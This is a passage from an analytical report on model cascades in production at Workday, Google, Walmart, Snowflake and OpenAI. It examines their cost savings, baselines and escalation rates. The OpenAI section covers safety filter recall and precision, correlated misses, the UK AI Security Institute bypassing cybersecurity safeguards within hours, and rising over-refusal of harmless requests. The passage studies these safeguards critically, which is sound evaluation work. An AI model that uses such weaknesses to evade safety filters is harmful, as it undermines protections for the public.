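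A before-and-after report can include the effects of changes other than the cascade. Suppose a company's cost per request falls by 30% in the month it launches a cascade, and its provider cuts prices by 25% in the same month. The price cut alone would have lowered the cost to 75% of its old level, so the cascade accounts only for the fall from 75% to 70%, a saving of about 7%. A company statement that doesn't explain how the saving was measured is weaker still, because outsiders can't make this correction.

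A/B tests can also miss some effects. If both groups share hardware, a cascade that shortens the queue for the expensive model also speeds up responses for the control group, so the test understates the benefit. In a trial of a safety filter, the company can count refusals and complaints, but attacks that the filter misses are as hard to find as in shadow deployment.

### A month-long trial at Workday

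*CascadeRec* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2027), released in November 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, reports an A/B test at the business software company Workday. The system recommends reports, dashboards and planning documents to financial analysts and handles about 1,000 requests a day. A conventional recommender picks the candidates, and a language model ranks them. A simple rule then determines whether to escalate the request to a second tier, which either runs a larger model or combines rankings from repeated calls. The second tier costs three to six times as much as the first.

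After more than a month, the cascade had cut inference cost by about 10%, with little added delay and no observed loss of quality.

Savings near 98% were impossible at that cost ratio. By the cost equation, even a cascade that escalated nothing would save at most 67% at a ratio of 3 and 83% at a ratio of 6.

The reported 10% saving is far below those ceilings, and Zhao and colleagues describe the old system in two ways. According to the abstract, it used the expensive tier for every request. If so, a 10% saving implies that 57% of requests escalated at a ratio of 3, or 73% at a ratio of 6. But Zhao and colleagues write that only a minority escalated, which should have saved at least 17% at a ratio of 3 or 33% at a ratio of 6. When describing the experiment, they say only that the control group got the uniform policy used before the cascade, which may have been cheaper than the second tier.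 Something else in the release may also have raised costs. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the 10% covers everything that shipped with the cascade, so it does not measure escalation alone.

Workday reports parity in quality, without effect sizes or confidence intervals, because the business data were still coming in. With this little traffic, the trial could have missed a modest loss. Thirty days at 1,000 requests a day, split evenly, gives each group 15,000 requests. If analysts opened a recommended item in 10% of requests, chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by about 0.7 points either way, so a fall from 10% to 9.5% could go unnoticed. The uncertainty would be larger if Workday assigned whole customers to each group, because a few customers send most of the requests.

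The sum saved is probably small as well. If a request cost five cents, a 10% saving on all the traffic would come to $5 a day. Workday also wanted to prevent slowdowns. When every request used an expensive model, a burst of requests from one large customer slowed the service for everyone. A cascade should ease that problem, but the paper gives no latency percentiles to show whether it did.

### Escalating users who can't benefit

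Workday can't release its customers' data, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the design on public records of film ratings and electronics reviews. Each test had 1,000 users, with histories cut to between 1 and 20 items. The cascade escalated everyone with five items or fewer, 60% of users, on the intuition that the system has the least information about them and so they need the most help. The second tier used the same model to produce three rankings and combined them. The score below is higher when the item the user chose next appears nearer the top.

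| Test and model | Score, no language model | Score, cheap tier alone | Score, cascade | Tokens per user, cheap tier alone | Tokens per user, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Mistral | 0.0636 | 0.0612 | 0.0614 | 1,335 | 3,313 |
| Films, Qwen | 0.0636 | 0.0629 | 0.0615 | 668 | 1,693 |
| Electronics, Mistral | 0.5380 | 0.4628 | 0.4500 | 2,686 | 6,780 |
| Electronics, Qwen | 0.5380 | 0.5004 | 0.5049 | 1,890 | 4,998 |

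The cascade used about two and a half times as many tokens as the cheap tier alone. It scored slightly higher than the cheap tier in two cases and lower in the other two. The conventional recommender, which used no language model, scored higher than both in all four cases.

For electronics users with a single known item, the recommender scored 0.507, Mistral's cheap tier 0.356 and the escalated version 0.337. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to missing information. One item in a prompt is little evidence of a person's taste, and asking three times adds no information, whereas the recommender has learned from the behaviour of all users. These cases are like the obscure trivia question in the earlier theory example, on which the cheap model does badly and the expensive one does hardly better.

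The paper also reports that the cascade used 40% to 50% fewer second-tier tokens than escalating everyone. Any rule that escalates 60% of users would save roughly that much, whichever users it picks. The tests did not include a larger model as the second tier, so they are stronger evidence against repeated sampling than against escalation in general. In production, Workday sets its escalation rule from the gains it measures for each group of users instead of using the rule tested in the paper.

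### Before-and-after reports from Google and Walmart

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline for finding image advertisements that break Google's policy on sexual content. Filters that use little compute selected about 400,000 (0.1%) of the 400 million images collected over 30 days for a language model to review. They looked for images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations, or received high scores from older models. They also removed duplicates. The system then copied each of the language model's labels to near-identical images, which doubled the number of advertisements labelled as violations. These labels guided the next round of selection.

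The pipeline labelled about twice as many images as an older model that did not use a language model, and with higher precision, so its recall was at least twice as high. Qiao and colleagues don't give the recall. They say the pipeline helped remove more than 15% of the appearances of policy-violating image ads, but don't explain how they counted the total.

The paper gives no cost figures either. The thousandfold cut in reviews is relative to running the language model on every image, which the paper calls impractical. The new pipeline probably cost more than the older model, which Google could have kept using. Copying labels also copies any mistakes, and a new kind of violation from an account with a clean record might never reach the language model.

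Walmart uses a cascade to judge how well products match search queries. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the cascade has produced more than 150 million labels since 2024, all offline. Its three models have 0.18, 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the team fine-tuned each on Walmart's data. The smallest settled 74.5% of the items. In tests, the cascade was right 89.1% of the time, against 88.9% for the largest model alone, and cost half as much. That saving is hard to reconcile with the paper's running times and the share of items that reach each model, from which the cost equation gives a saving of 78%.

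The time needed to get a batch of labels fell from five days with human annotators to between one and three hours. Staging explains little of this drop, because the largest model takes 0.2 seconds per item and could label 10,000 items in about half an hour without a cascade. The smallest model alone was right 87.5% of the time, 1.6 points less than the cascade, and ran 40 times faster than the largest. An operator who could accept that lower accuracy would not need the other two models.

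### Snowflake's production engine and public data

Snowflake sells a database in which customers can filter rows by a description in plain language, such as support calls in which the customer sounds frustrated. *Cortex AISQL* (Liskowski, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that avoids sending every row to a large model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scores each row, and one with 70 billion judges only the rows that score between two thresholds. The system learns the thresholds while the query runs, using a version of SUPG, the sampling method for rare targets. Customers can cap the share of rows that the large model reads. Once a query reaches its cap, the remaining uncertain rows keep the small model's answer.

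Liskowski and colleagues ran the cascade on Snowflake's production software, but with six public datasets of about 3,500 to 400,000 rows. These are the averages:

| Method | Time | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model on every row | 976 s | 0.813 | 0.829 | 0.812 |
| Cascade | 336 s | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.777 |
| Small model on every row | 296 s | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.659 |

The cascade took 66% less time than the large model and closed about three quarters of the gap in F1 between the two models. Here too, the ratio between the stages limits the saving, which could not exceed 70% on average because the small model took 30% as long as the large one. The speedup varied by dataset, from 1.2 times on spotting duplicate questions to 5.9 times on one set of factual questions, though the abstract gives the range as 2 to 6 times.

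Liskowski and colleagues measured running time, not price, and did not report escalation rates or results on customers' own data. It is also unclear how often customers' queries use a cascade. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), a benchmark built on Snowflake's language functions, describes each function as running on one fixed model at any given time.

Another change to the same system saved far more time. Some queries compare every row of one table with every row of another, which takes one model call per pair. Snowflake rewrites many of these so that the model reads each row once and picks its matches from a list. Across eight tests, the rewritten queries ran 15 to 70 times faster and were often more accurate. An operator with a large bill might therefore look for unnecessary calls before trying to make each call cheaper.

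### OpenAI's two-tier safeguard

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage biology filter. A fast classifier flags content about biology, whether or not it is harmful, and a reasoning model then determines whether the flagged content is too dangerous to show. The filter checks all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

A topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent, and two stages that answer different questions have less reason to make the same mistakes. The disadvantage is that harmless biology questions escalate too. OpenAI published detection figures for each stage in 2025 and for the whole filter in July 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026):

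| What OpenAI tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, 2025 | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model, 2025 | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Whole filter, biology, 2026 | 94.8% | not given |
| Whole filter, cybersecurity, 2026 | 80.6% | not given |

OpenAI tested the classifier on content resembling ordinary traffic, and the reasoning model on hard cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. Because the test sets differed, multiplying the two recall figures from 2025, which gives 80%, doesn't give the recall of the whole filter.

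The share of traffic that the classifier escalates is about 1.3 times (0.960/0.737) the share that concerns biology. If biology made up 3% of traffic, 3.9% would escalate. OpenAI doesn't give biology's share of traffic or the filter's cost and delay, so outsiders can't calculate the saving. Anthropic did publish compute figures for its filter.

By 2026 the filter also covered cybersecurity. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal states, as activation probes do. A flag from any first-stage classifier escalates the content. In cybersecurity, the filter caught 74.9% of cases when checking the prompt, 79.8% when checking the answer, and 80.6% overall. If a flag on either counted and the two checks made independent mistakes, the overall figure would be about 95%. The prompt check apparently also missed nearly every case that the answer check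 missed.

The UK's AI Security Institute bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the filter's verdicts and reasoning, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two-tier design and includes test results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure the filter alone.

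### Which results reach the public

Published reports probably lean towards successes, by an unknown amount, because a company that tries a cascade and drops it has little reason to write a paper about it. ChatGPT's router is a partial exception, since its users noticed both its arrival and its removal. The timing of publication adds to this bias. Workday published its paper before the final results of its trial, and a company with poor interim results would be more likely to wait.

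Companies can count tokens exactly but have much more freedom in choosing a baseline, so the baseline is a bigger concern than chance in their cost figures. Google's thousandfold reduction, Walmart's 50% and Snowflake's 66% all compare a cascade with running the most expensive model on everything, but none of the three companies reports having used that approach before the cascade.

The escalation rate is usually the most useful number missing from these reports. With that rate, the cost ratio and the baseline, a reader can recalculate a saving, as is possible with Walmart's figures. Workday says only that it escalates a minority of requests, and Snowflake and OpenAI give no rate.

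### Prices and traffic after launch

A cascade's saving can shrink after launch if model prices change. In the 2023 FrugalGPT test, the most expensive model cost 150 times as much as the cheapest. Laurent (2026) reports in *AI Model Routing* that on 5 September 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 cost only five times as much per token as its Haiku 4.5. At that ratio, a cascade that tries the smaller model first and escalates 10% of requests saves 70% compared with sending every request to the larger model, assuming requests of equal length. If the provider then halved the price of the larger model alone, the saving would drop to 50%, and the amount saved per request would fall by nearly two thirds. Savings can also grow after launch. LiteLLM staff kept adjusting the settings of a router that chooses among models, and the estimated monthly saving grew from 42.9% to 60.7%.

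Changes in traffic can also raise costs. In the million-item example, suppose users start asking about a new subject and the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests instead of 5%. The escalation rate doubles to about 10%, and the total cost rises by about 70%, from 3.5 to 6.0 million units. The saving compared with running the expensive stage on every item falls only from 93% to 88%, so an operator who tracks that percentage could overlook the change until the bill arrives or the second stage runs out of capacity.

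A cap on escalations, like the one Snowflake offers, keeps cost steady but lets accuracy fall, because more of the uncertain items keep the cheap model's answer.

The escalation rate would be almost useless for detecting a change in attacks. In the example, only 950 of the 50,900 escalated requests are harmful. If attackers found wording that got every harmful request past the first stage, recall would fall to zero, but the escalation rate would fall only from 5.09% to 5.00%.

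Rokon and colleagues found that outdated confidence adjustments lower accuracy without any visible error, so Walmart refits them every quarter on 50,000 recent items. In their tests, even small departures from the input format used in training cut accuracy by 10% to 15%.

Zhao and colleagues found a more extreme case in their film tests. Qwen wrote essays about films instead of returning the required list, and 97% of its answers were unusable. The system used the conventional recommender's order when an answer was unusable, so the quality scores looked normal even though the language model contributed almost nothing. The team noticed the fault only because it logged how often each model's output was usable. A stricter prompt cut the failure rate to about 10% on films.
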